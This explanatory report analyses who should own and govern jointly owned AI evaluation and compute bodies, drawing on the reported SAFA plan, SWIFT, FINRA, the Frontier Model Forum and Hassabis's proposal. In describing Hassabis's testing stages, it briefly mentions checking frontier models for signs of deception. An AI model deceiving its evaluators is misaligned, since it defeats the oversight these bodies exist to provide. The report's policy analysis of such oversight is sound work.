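# Ownership and board design for jointly owned AI evaluation and compute bodies

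## What a jointly owned body is and how it is governed

A joint body is an organisation that several other organisations own or control and whose services they use. Competitors set one up when they all need a service that none of them wants to pay for alone or would trust a rival to run. Banks share payment networks this way, and research institutions share supercomputers. In artificial intelligence (AI), a joint body can handle evaluation, compute or both. An evaluation body tests AI models or sets the standards by which others test them. A compute body owns or runs the data centres and specialised chips that developers use to train and operate their models, and divides the computing capacity among its owners.

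People who design joint bodies have to decide who owns them and who sits on their boards. This became a practical question for AI in September 2026, when news reports described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to found their own standards body. All three are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. There is little experience with joint bodies in AI, so most of the evidence on ownership and boards comes from older ones in finance, nuclear power, accounting and supercomputing.

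### Owners, board and officers

A joint body has three layers of control. The owners (in a non-profit, the members) are the top layer and hold votes. They elect or appoint the directors and can usually remove them. The board also needs the owners' consent, often by a large majority, for a list of decisions called reserved matters. These commonly include admitting a new owner, rewriting the constitution, borrowing above a set sum and closing the body down.

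The board ranks below the owners and directs the body. It approves the strategy and budget, hires and dismisses the chief executive, and is legally responsible for the body as a whole. The officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) run the body day to day under the board. An officer may also sit on the board.

Whether one owner can block a reserved matter alone depends on the majority required and how the votes are divided. Suppose three owners hold a third of the votes each and reserved matters need 75 per cent. Any two owners have only about 67 per cent, so each owner has a veto. With five equal owners, any four have 80 per cent, so it takes two to block a decision. A clause that gives every founder a veto at the start can therefore stop doing so as the body grows. But if admitting new owners is a reserved matter, any one of the three founders can prevent that growth and so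 keep its veto.

An owner director is a board member named by one owner, usually from among its own employees. An independent director has no material tie to any owner or to the management, such as a job, a large shareholding or a valuable contract. Every director normally owes the body a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for it. Under English company law and the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors owe that duty to the body itself, not to the owner who appointed them. A Google employee on the board of a testing body would therefore have to vote for the good of the testing body, even though Google still paid her salary and decided on her promotion.

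Most disputes about board design stem from that conflict. The law normally requires a director with a conflict to disclose it, and may require them to withdraw from the decision (recusal). But recusal applies to single decisions, and the employer of an owner director on an evaluation body has an interest in nearly every decision.

The duty of loyalty also depends on what the body is for. In an ordinary company, directors owe loyalty, roughly, to the company's long-run value for all its shareholders. Directors of a non-profit instead owe loyalty to the purpose that the founders wrote into its charter. When a test result is ambiguous, a director whose charter says "to promote the safe release of frontier models" would lean toward a somewhat different decision than if it said "to protect the public from dangerous models".

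Counting board seats gives only a first indication of who controls a joint body, because the board may not make the most important decisions. For example, the founders could let the technical staff decide whether a model has failed a safety test, with an appeal to the board, or they could require a board vote. If the board votes, owner directors judge their own employers and their employers' rivals, and anyone reading the minutes can see this. If the staff decide, the owners can influence the result only through the budget and the choice of chief executive, which is slower and harder to detect.

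### Legal forms

The legal form the founders choose sets the defaults for all of this. The table gives the usual defaults under American and English law and closely related legal systems. Founders can change many of them by agreement, and details vary by jurisdiction.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who may take profits | How an owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share company | Shareholders, normally in proportion to their shares; an agreement among them may give each a seat | Shareholders, through dividends | It sells its shares, often after offering them to the other owners |
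| Limited liability company | Whoever the operating agreement names; the company need not have a board | Members, in the proportions the agreement sets | On the agreement's terms; in Delaware a member cannot resign early unless the agreement allows it |
| Non-profit membership corporation | Members, under the bylaws; in some, the board chooses part of its own successors | Nobody; any surplus stays in the body | It resigns, settles what it owes and usually takes nothing out |
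| Cooperative | Members, often with one vote each, sometimes with votes weighted by use | Members, usually in proportion to their use of the service | It resigns and gets its capital back, often at face value and after a delay |
| Body created by statute | Whoever the statute names, often a minister or a regulator | Usually nobody | As the statute provides; a firm may have to leave the line of business |

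Strictly speaking, nobody owns a non-profit. The members control it through their votes but cannot pay themselves its surplus, so the "owners" of a non-profit evaluation body are the members who vote. The ban on distributing profits does less to reduce conflicts of interest than one might hope. A lab that belongs to an evaluation body never expected dividends from it, but the body's standards affect the timing and cost of the lab's own products, so the lab benefits from lenient ones.

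How profits are shared matters more in a compute body than in an evaluation body. If one owner uses half the machines and another hardly uses them, the heavy user will want low prices because it pays more of the fees, while the light user will prefer high prices and a dividend. Cooperatives reduce this conflict by returning any surplus to members in proportion to use. SWIFT, the banks' messaging network, is a cooperative under Belgian law and is owned by its customers. Governments can also create a shared facility through legislation, as the European Union did in 2018 when it set up its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, by regulation.

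The limited liability company gives founders the most freedom but gives outsiders the least assurance. Delaware lets founders reduce or remove directors' fiduciary duties in the operating agreement, but not the basic obligation of good faith and fair dealing. That may be sensible for a data centre shared by a few large firms with good lawyers. But in a body that tells the public which models are safe, removing fiduciary duties would eliminate one of the few legal duties that a director appointed by an owner has to anyone but her employer.

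The terms for leaving deserve as much attention as votes. An owner that can leave easily has influence over the board even if it holds only one of fifteen seats, especially if it pays a large part of the budget. A rule that a firm must give up its trade if it leaves requires a law, since private founders cannot create such a rule by contract among themselves.

### Evaluation bodies and compute bodies

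Evaluation bodies and compute bodies can use the same legal forms and the same kinds of director, but owners have different interests in each.

A jointly owned evaluation body judges the models of the companies that own it. Suppose companies A, B and C own one, and A has a new model ready. If testing delays the release by two months, B and C can use that time to sell to A's customers. Each owner therefore gains when the body judges a rival harshly, and on a board with one director from each owner, B and C can outvote A. But all three will submit more models, and C's director knows that A will vote on C's next release, so the owners also have a reason to be lenient with each other. Evidence from older bodies is needed to tell which incentive is stronger in practice, because the ownership structure alone doesn't settle it.

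The interests change again when the board votes on the general standard instead of a single model. A strict standard would delay A, B and C and take up their staff's time, so they share a reason to keep it loose. They may also share a reason to make it strict in ways that they can easily meet and a smaller competitor cannot. On the risk of a loose standard, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that the labs' technical knowledge should inform the rules, but holds that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI adds that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year. This is a strong argument against letting the labs write the standard alone, but it is less useful against rules that are too harsh on rivals, which a ban on weak rules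 would not prevent.

The owners of a compute body are also its customers, and they compete for its limited capacity. If a cluster can do 100 units of work a week and three owners ask for 50, 40 and 30, at least one of them will get less than it asked for. Every allocation rule favours one of them. Owners will also disagree about when to expand, because a company short of capacity wants new machines now and a company with its own data centres would prefer not to pay for them. Because chips lose value quickly, a departing owner's stake may be worth little.

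The two kinds of body also differ in who is harmed when the owners govern badly. An owner that gets less than its share of a compute body's capacity will notice within days, and it has a vote, a contract and probably legal counsel. If an evaluation body is too lenient, the harm falls mainly on users of unsafe models and the public, who have no vote in it. Owner control is therefore easier to defend for shared computing than for shared testing. Even for shared computing it can be criticized, since a compute body may serve or turn away customers who own no part of it.

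A single organisation can be both an evaluation body and a compute body. Large-scale testing of frontier models takes a great deal of computing power, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave this as one reason industry would have to supply most of the money for a testing body. If the owners supply the computers as well as the money, the testers depend on the companies they are testing for both.

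### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the provisional name of an evaluation body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning. The idea began as a more official body. In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. On 20 July Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, said the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input. Three days later the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a design.

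The template in each case was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry. It also monitors trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, and it answers to a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it.

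The AI version then lost its government half. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration for a draft White House executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

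Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already in talks about an AI safety standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a body modelled after FINRA, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a body that the three would create "on their own, without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

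Most of what the public knows about the design comes from that one article and its unnamed sources. Stan noted that The Next Web, which published her piece, had not independently verified it. OpenAI's statement of 15 September confirms the collaboration and the model, but not the details.

The functions under discussion were these, in 李's account:

- support for tests by third parties before a lab releases a model;
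- rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- a way to turn the safety promises that each lab has already made voluntarily into practice;
- a system for accrediting independent auditors.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes the main task as setting practical benchmarks for the three companies' public commitments, a narrower job than writing rules for an industry. It also describes direct help to developers who test their own models, whereas 李 refers to third parties. This difference matters a great deal for judging how independent the testing would be.

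The list resembles parts of FINRA's work. Accrediting auditors is similar to licensing brokers, and incident reports would supply some of the information that FINRA gets by watching the market. FINRA's enforcement powers have no counterpart yet. Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers remained unstated, and without a statute it is hard to see what they could be beyond publicity, expulsion and whatever penalties the members accept by contract. Expulsion would be a weaker penalty than it is at FINRA, because an expelled lab could go on releasing models, while an expelled broker can lose its livelihood.

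The working group had also not decided whether the body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests frontier models. According to 李, some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex work and wanted to add further tests to its own, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the body would divide the labour. A body that tests models needs large amounts of computing and access to its owners' unreleased systems, while one that only writes standards needs a small staff and little secret information.

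Membership was also undecided. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers (those who publish their models for anyone to run) out of the first round of evaluations, but might cover them once their models reached a capability threshold that SAFA would set. A company could thus come under standards that three of its competitors had written, without a vote on them. 李 reports that some people in the industry feared a barrier to entry, above all for open-source developers. The head of the Canadian lab Cohere had already used the word "cartel". A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded earlier, had a different doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

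There is even less information about ownership. 李's account doesn't give the body's legal form, number of board seats or voting rule. It describes discussions about filling the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, so the founders appear to have been choosing people for the lower two layers of control before announcing who would make up the top one.

### The plan's status in December 2026

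In early October 2026 a news aggregator reported that SAFA had launched. No established news organisation appears to have confirmed this, and later events fit better with SAFA still being in preparation.

By then the federal government had taken another route. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent committee of its own board. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and designates no agency to supervise it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and these meetings could grow into a joint body or make one seem unnecessary. Meta and Nvidia signed even though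 their chief executives had opposed the earlier federal plan.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still asking for what SAFA was supposed to supply. He proposed that developers work together towards common norms for evaluating frontier models, according to 24.kg's Russian-language report *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* quotes his further suggestion of common limits on development, which labs would measure partly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. His appeal is only indirect evidence that SAFA was not yet operating, since an existing body might not have reached these questions. Still, one would expect a founder to mention the body if it were operating.

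Tam's *United States*, a survey from late November, lists bipartisan bills in Congress on independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, none of which had become law. States had gone further. Illinois, for example, will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. State law and the White House accord were therefore increasing demand for accredited auditors, whether or not SAFA existed to accredit them.

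On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December as the date for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 as the target for the first meeting of each company's independent board committee. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) covers a reception in London the next day, attended by representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis, now DeepMind's chair, backed a set of general principles there. Neither article mentions a jointly owned body.

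On the best available evidence, SAFA was still a plan in early December 2026, with no published constitution or announced board. The launch window that The Information had reported, the end of 2026 or early 2027, had not yet passed.

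## The case for a board of owners

The simplest constitution for SAFA would give each founder one vote and one seat on the board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have a board of this kind at the Frontier Model Forum. Until October 2026, the banks and other financial firms that own SWIFT filled every seat on its board with their own employees. Defenders of owner boards argue that the users of a shared service know it best and suffer from its mistakes, and that rivals will share their secrets only with a body they control.

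### Why users might make the best owners

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that a firm could be owned by any one group of its "patrons", meaning everyone who deals with it, including customers, workers, lenders and suppliers. A group that does not own the firm has to protect itself by contract, which is expensive when the firm has few competitors or when the group cannot easily leave or judge the quality of what it buys. A group that owns the firm avoids these contracting costs but takes on ownership costs, because it has to supervise the managers, bear any losses and reach decisions together. The best arrangement has the lowest total of both kinds of cost across all patrons.

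Hansmann thought that which group should own a firm depended on the industry, the law and the technology. In a later summary, *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), he notes that firms owned by their customers, suppliers or employees are surprisingly numerous in modern economies.

A shared network shows why customers might want to be owners. If the network costs 100 to run and its users pay 130 in fees, an outside owner keeps the extra 30. If the users own the network, the 30 comes back to them as dividends or lower fees, so as a group they gain nothing by overcharging themselves. A light user with many shares would still vote for high prices, so the users also need a rule that keeps each one's shares roughly in proportion to its use.

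Users most need protection from overcharging after they have built their systems around a service. A bank that has connected its payment software to one network cannot switch quickly when the price goes up, and neither can a lab that has written its training code for one cluster's chips. The lab could sign a long contract in advance, but nobody can predict which chips or tests it will need in four years. Owners can vote on these questions as they come up.

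The people who use a service also know it in detail. Two of SWIFT's directors are Arthur Ambrose, who leads about 22,000 operations staff at Citi, and Mark Monaco, who runs payments at Bank of America, according to SWIFT's *Supervisory Board* (2026). If SWIFT failed, both would hear about it from their own staff, while an outside director would depend more on SWIFT's management. The gap in knowledge between owner directors and outside directors is probably wider in AI testing. A lab's staff know how they trained a model, what it could do before they added safeguards and which public tests may have leaked into its training data. But an owner director can use this knowledge to steer the tests away from her employer's weak points.

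Owners who pay for a body have a reason to restrain its managers, who may want a larger staff and budget. This restraint is mostly a benefit in a payment network or a shared cluster, but less clearly so in an evaluation body, where cutting the testing budget also makes the tests easier to pass.

The argument about secrets is more specific to AI. A lab that submits an unreleased model gives the testers one of its most valuable trade secrets, and a lab that reports a security incident gives them evidence that regulators or plaintiffs could use against it. As an owner, the lab helps choose the officers who hold this material and can vote to replace them if they leak it. But labs already let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine frontier models without owning any part of it, so they do not require control for every kind of disclosure. Control may matter more for incident reports, since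 a lab that distrusts the recipient can write a vague report more easily than it can submit a fake model.

### How SWIFT ties ownership to use

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks, though it does not hold the money. It is a user-owned cooperative, and central banks oversee it. Its shares follow use in four steps, according to SWIFT's by-laws (2024) and its page for shareholders:

1. A new shareholder starts with one share.
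2. At least every three years, the board works out what each shareholder paid for network services in the previous calendar year, including payments by subsidiaries that it controls.
3. The board assigns shares in proportion to those payments. Shareholders whose proportion has fallen give up shares and the others buy new ones, at a value that the board derives from SWIFT's latest accounts.
4. An eligible user that has stayed out must become a shareholder if its payments entitle it to five shares or more.

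A bank that made 1 per cent of the shareholders' payments to SWIFT would hold about 1 per cent of its shares. SWIFT had 108,192 shares at the start of 2024, so the bank would hold about 1,080, worth about €11 million at the June 2026 price of €10,460 each. If its proportion of the payments then halved, it would give up about 540 shares at the next reallocation and SWIFT would pay it their value. The bank cannot sell its shares to anyone else, except as part of a merger or similar restructuring. No outside investor can therefore buy control of SWIFT, and a bank that now sends few messages cannot keep a large holding for the dividends.

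However, the rule adjusts slowly because shares reflect one year's payments and can then stay fixed for three years. A vote may therefore rest on payments from four years earlier. This delay is probably acceptable for banks, but a frontier lab's use of a shared cluster could grow tenfold in that time. A compute body that adopted a similar rule would have to reallocate shares far more often.

Most of SWIFT's users are not owners. In 2025 it had about 2,400 shareholders and more than 11,500 connected organisations, according to its *Position Specification*, a recruitment document for a board post. Subsidiaries account for part of the difference, since their payments count towards the parent's shares. Ordinary companies that use the network would not normally qualify as shareholders, because shareholders must all be in the same type of business.

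At the general meeting each share carries one vote, but shareholders from one country can cast no more than 20 per cent of the votes represented there. Changing the by-laws takes 75 per cent of the votes cast.

Until October 2026, SWIFT's board had up to 25 seats. SWIFT ranked countries by the total shares held in each, according to its governance page. Shareholders in each of the top six countries together proposed two directors, and those in each of the next ten proposed one, which made 22. Shareholders elsewhere could join together across countries to propose the last three. If they put forward more than three candidates, the board kept those whose groups held the most shares. The general meeting then voted on the nominees.

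This gave large users more seats than small ones, but seats varied less than use did. The country with the most shares had two seats out of 25, or 8 per cent, whether it held 10 or 30 per cent of the shares, and the country ranked sixth also had two. Every director had to work for a shareholder or a related organisation, which ruled out independent directors. A reallocation could also change who sat on the board. Funds Europe's *Swift adds seven to its board* (2012) reports that SWIFT appointed seven directors after a reallocation and the end of several terms.

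The Belgian Parliament helped to end this system in April 2025, when it approved a law that required SWIFT to replace its board with a supervisory board and a separate management board, and to have independent directors chair three of the committees. The old board had already started its own reform in 2023 to separate the representation of shareholders and customers from the supervision of the company.

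The supervisory board that took over has 15 members: a chair, four independent directors and ten directors affiliated with shareholders (SWIFT's announcement of October 2026). A 25-member council now represents shareholders and users but lacks the board's power to oversee the managers. The chair, Graeme Munro, is a managing director at J.P. Morgan, although Mint's *National Payments Corporation of India chief Dilip Asbe joins Swift board* (2026) calls him independent. Bank employees therefore hold 11 of the 15 seats.

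SWIFT's reform is mixed evidence for owner boards. Its directors decided that the same 25 people should not both represent their countries' banks and supervise the managers, but the owners kept a large majority on the board even though a legislature was rewriting the rules. SWIFT's success is also hard to attribute to its ownership, because it has operated since 1973 with few serious rivals and a network becomes more useful with every bank that joins. An investor-owned SWIFT might have grown just as large and charged more.

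### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest precedent for SAFA in AI, because its members are frontier labs and other large technology companies. Four companies founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2025. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, according to its *Our mission*. That section covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, not charities. Representatives of its members make up the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. Members' fees fund the Forum, and it does not lobby.

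When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, its founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds within months (Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*). In 2024 the Forum's mission page still described a global advisory board as a future plan, and by September 2026 the page no longer mentioned one. The Forum may take outside advice in other ways, but the episode shows how easily an owner board can let a promise to outsiders lapse when no outsider can enforce it.

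The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale and to publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks. Applicants must also show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release and that they support outside evaluations, and they must commit to at least three years of funding. These are serious conditions, especially the one about delaying a release.

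Once members are admitted, the Forum's work is cooperative. It runs a fund for AI safety research, arranges for members to share information, publishes technical reports and brings specialists together to discuss subjects such as biological and cyber risks. Its three mandates and its membership criteria do not include inspecting members' models or penalising members that break their commitments. It does not appear to have publicly disciplined any member.

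The Forum supports one part of the case for owner boards, because rival labs have paid for a body they control and agreed to exchange sensitive information through it. The Forum does not issue verdicts, so it offers little evidence that labs would accept an unfavourable one from such a body. SAFA would be the harder test, at least if it accredited the labs' auditors or ran tests itself.

### When owners want different things

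Hansmann counted making decisions together among the costs of ownership, and he thought this cost became very high when owners had different interests. In *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore examined this problem for stock and commodity exchanges, which their trading members traditionally owned. They compared a members' cooperative with an exchange under an outside owner. The two differ in who holds the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever the contracts leave open. Hart and Moore found that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition increases and as its members' interests become more skewed, with a few members wanting something very different from the rest.

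Giving each member one vote can block an upgrade that is worth more than it costs. For example, five members are considering an upgrade that costs 10, which they would split equally, so each would pay 2. The upgrade is worth 12 to the largest member and 1 to each of the other four, or 16 in all, so it should go ahead. But the members reject it by 4 votes to 1, because each small member would pay 2 for something worth 1.

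Suppose they instead give each member votes in proportion to the value it receives. The largest member then has 12 of the 16 votes and passes the upgrade alone. But it would also pass a second upgrade that costs the same and is worth 6 to it and nothing to the others.

| | First upgrade | Second upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the largest member | 12 | 6 |
| Value to each of the other four | 1 | 0 |
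| Largest member's gain after paying 2 | +10 | +4 |
| Each other member's gain after paying 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Gain for all five together | +6 | −4 |
| Result with one vote each | Rejected | Rejected |
| Result with votes by value | Passed | Passed |

The first upgrade should be approved and the second should be blocked. Equal votes would block both, and votes by value would approve both. A cap on the largest member's votes, like SWIFT's cap for countries, would block the second upgrade but could also block the first.

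The members might solve the problem with a deal. If the largest member paid each of the others 1.50 to vote for the first upgrade, it would still be 4 better off and each of them would gain 0.50. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, exclude such deals by assuming that members have private information, so a small member could pretend that the upgrade was worthless to it and hold out for more money. This assumption is plausible for SWIFT, which has thousands of owners, but probably too pessimistic for three labs that know each other well and can trade concessions across many decisions. Hart and Moore's model may therefore overstate how badly a small owner board would vote.

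The members could also split the cost in proportion to the benefit. The largest member would then pay 7.50 for the first upgrade and the others about 0.63 each, and all would vote yes because all would gain. The largest member would vote no on the second upgrade, because it would have to pay the full 10 for something worth only 6 to it. SWIFT's fees come close to this arrangement when an upgrade benefits banks in proportion to the messages they send. They fit less well when the benefit depends little on message volume, as with a security tool that helps small banks most because large banks have built their own.

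An outside investor who owned the body could make the right decision on both upgrades by selling them separately. The largest member would pay up to 12 for the first, and nobody would pay more than 6 for the second, so the investor would build only the first. The investor does worse when an improvement reaches all customers at a single price. Suppose a third upgrade costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of four customers but only 1 to the fifth, who already pays 4 and would leave if the price rose by more than 1. Raising the price by 1 would bring in 5 more. Raising it by 3 would bring in 12 more from the four who stay but lose the 4 that the fifth pays, for a net gain of 8. Neither increase covers the cost, so the investor would turn down an upgrade worth 13 in total. Five owners splitting the cost equally would pay 2 each and approve it by 4 votes to 1.

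The investor's mistake comes from focusing on the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving. Hart and Moore's 1998 paper has a general version of this result. When the members of a cooperative all rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best one, while an outside owner typically designs the service for the marginal customer instead of the average one. Under perfect competition the outside owner does best, because a cooperative uses any cost advantage to shield its members from competitive pressure. A cooperative's vote can also reflect the median member, whose preferences may be far from the average. The median member valued the first upgrade at 1, but the average value was 3.2.

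The later history of exchanges fits this theory. *Marketplace Platforms or Exchanges?*, a 2016 conference paper, reports that all the major stock and derivatives exchanges have changed from member-owned cooperatives into listed companies over about fifty years, and that the market has become more fragmented. Several of the largest, including London and New York, changed after Hart and Moore's 1996 article, which makes them stronger evidence for the theory. But electronic trading made exchanges more expensive to build in the same period, so the need for outside capital may explain part of the change.

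Frontier labs are few, but their interests differ in ways that resemble the example. A costly set of tests for open-source models would be worth a lot to their developers and much less to a lab that keeps its model on its own servers. If they shared the bill equally and had one vote each, the closed labs would reject the tests even if the total benefit exceeded the cost. SAFA's founders therefore have a reason besides suppressing competition to begin without Meta and many open-source developers. For the same reason, a founders' board would probably invest too little in tests for open models, even though it may later want to bring those models under its standards.

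### Narrowing the task

Defenders of owner boards reply that founders should narrow the body's task until the owners' interests align. A board that decides only a few questions on which its owners broadly agree will rarely face a choice like the first upgrade. An owner that wants something the others don't can buy it elsewhere.

SWIFT's constitution keeps its purpose narrow. The company exists to carry financial messages for the collective benefit of its shareholders, and changing that purpose takes 80 per cent of the votes cast, more than an ordinary change to the by-laws. Limiting admission to firms in the same type of business also keeps the owners alike. Banks compete hard for customers, but they all want their messages to arrive quickly and securely, so they have few reasons to vote against each other on this work. The Frontier Model Forum also has a narrow purpose. It concentrates on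 severe risks to public safety, such as chemical and biological weapons, and stays out of lobbying, where its members' interests often diverge.

A successful body's task is hard to keep narrow, because success attracts new work. SWIFT is building a blockchain-based ledger on which financial firms can exchange tokenised assets (digital versions of assets such as deposits or securities). Banks that plan to issue their own tokens may want different things from this ledger than banks that only need to receive them. The redesign of SWIFT's board began for other reasons, but the new board will have to settle questions on which SWIFT's owners may agree less than they do about messaging.

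Hart and Moore's result about unanimous members concerns what is best for the members, and a decision all the owners agree on may still be bad for other people. The public also depends on an evaluation body's service, and no contract protects it. Ordinary people cannot judge the quality of a safety test, and many of those whom an unsafe model could harm never chose to use it. In Hansmann's terms they are the patrons with the highest costs of contracting, but they are far too numerous and varied to run the body as owners. For services whose quality buyers cannot judge, Hansmann's explanation of non-profits suggests an organisation that no group of patrons owns. A non-profit whose voting members are all labs has the legal form he described but lacks its main advantage, separation from interested parties.

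The reply therefore works better for some of SAFA's proposed functions than for others. All the labs would benefit from a common format for incident reports and from secure facilities where outside testers could examine their models, and an owner board could probably run both well. But all the labs would also benefit from lenient auditors. If SAFA accredited the firms that audit its owners, a narrow task would make the owners more likely to agree on leniency.

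## The case for a majority of independent directors

Supporters of a mixed board accept much of the argument for having owners on the board. Each owner keeps a seat, so the board can draw on the owners' knowledge, and the owners stay willing to share secrets with the body. But independent directors hold enough seats to outvote the owners. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI came from Demis Hassabis, two months before news of SAFA emerged.

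### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, which would pay for world-class technical staff and computing power. The board would include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives".

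He described the testing in three stages:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that meets them counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. Other models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share frontier-class models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and may also look for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with national security.
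3. Once the tests prove effective, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US market.

At first the body would consult the labs about the tests. Later it would write its own held-out tests, which developers have not seen. A board of owners would have a reason to delay this step, because developers cannot train their models to pass tests they have not seen.

In the essay, Hassabis did not specify a number of seats or promise outsiders a majority. He proposed the majority in his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which describes a "majority-independent board" of Turing Award winners (the Turing Award is the highest prize in computing) and other experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Without a majority, independent experts on a board can be outvoted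 every time.

The proposal won praise from people who rarely agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed it. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

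These endorsements concerned outside testing more than the board, and some supporters preferred a different institution. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it opened. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the tests mandatory. The reception is therefore good evidence that the labs would accept outside tests, but weak evidence that they would accept a board they could not control.

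### How outsiders change the vote

Suppose SAFA had a board of seven, with one director from each of the three labs and four independent directors, and that every decision needed four votes. Two labs could delay the third lab's model by themselves on a board of three owners, but on this board they would also need the votes of two independents. If all three labs wanted to loosen a standard, they would need one independent to vote with them. The four independents, if they all agreed, could tighten a standard even if all three labs objected.

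Each lab therefore has a selfish reason to accept independent directors. It can no longer join a 2 to 1 majority against a competitor, but its competitors can no longer form one against it. A lab that expects to release the strongest model, and so to face the most scrutiny, might find this trade worthwhile.

Independent directors also make recusal workable. If a lab's director withdraws from a vote on that lab's model, a board with only the three owners' directors leaves the decision to the lab's two competitors. If those two also withdraw because their labs would gain from a delay, nobody is left to vote. On the board of seven, the four independents could still decide.

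However, a majority of one is easily lost. If one independent is absent, the vote can end in a 3 to 3 tie, and if one sides with the labs, the labs win. With six independents and three labs, the independents could lose one vote and still win 5 to 4, but the founders would have to find two more suitable people. A board majority also gives outsiders no control over reserved matters, such as admitting a new member.

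### FINRA's board

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's body and SAFA, lists 22 governors on its board. Ten come from industry, eleven represent the public, and one is the chief executive. The by-laws in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* allow 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry governors.

FINRA's chief executive counts as neither a public nor an industry governor, so the 11 public governors outnumber the ten from industry but hold exactly half of the 22 seats. A FINRA news release about new governors described a majority of 12 public seats on a board of 22, but 12 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive would make 23. The number of public governors has changed over time. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, counted 13 out of 24, which was a majority, but PIABA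 still thought that the industry had substantial control.

With half the seats, the public governors can block any motion that needs a majority but cannot pass one without help. Whether half would be enough for an evaluation body depends on what happens when the board does not act. If a model needs the board's approval before release, independent directors with half the votes can withhold it. If a lab may release its model unless the board votes to stop it, the independent directors need a majority, because a tied vote lets the release go ahead.

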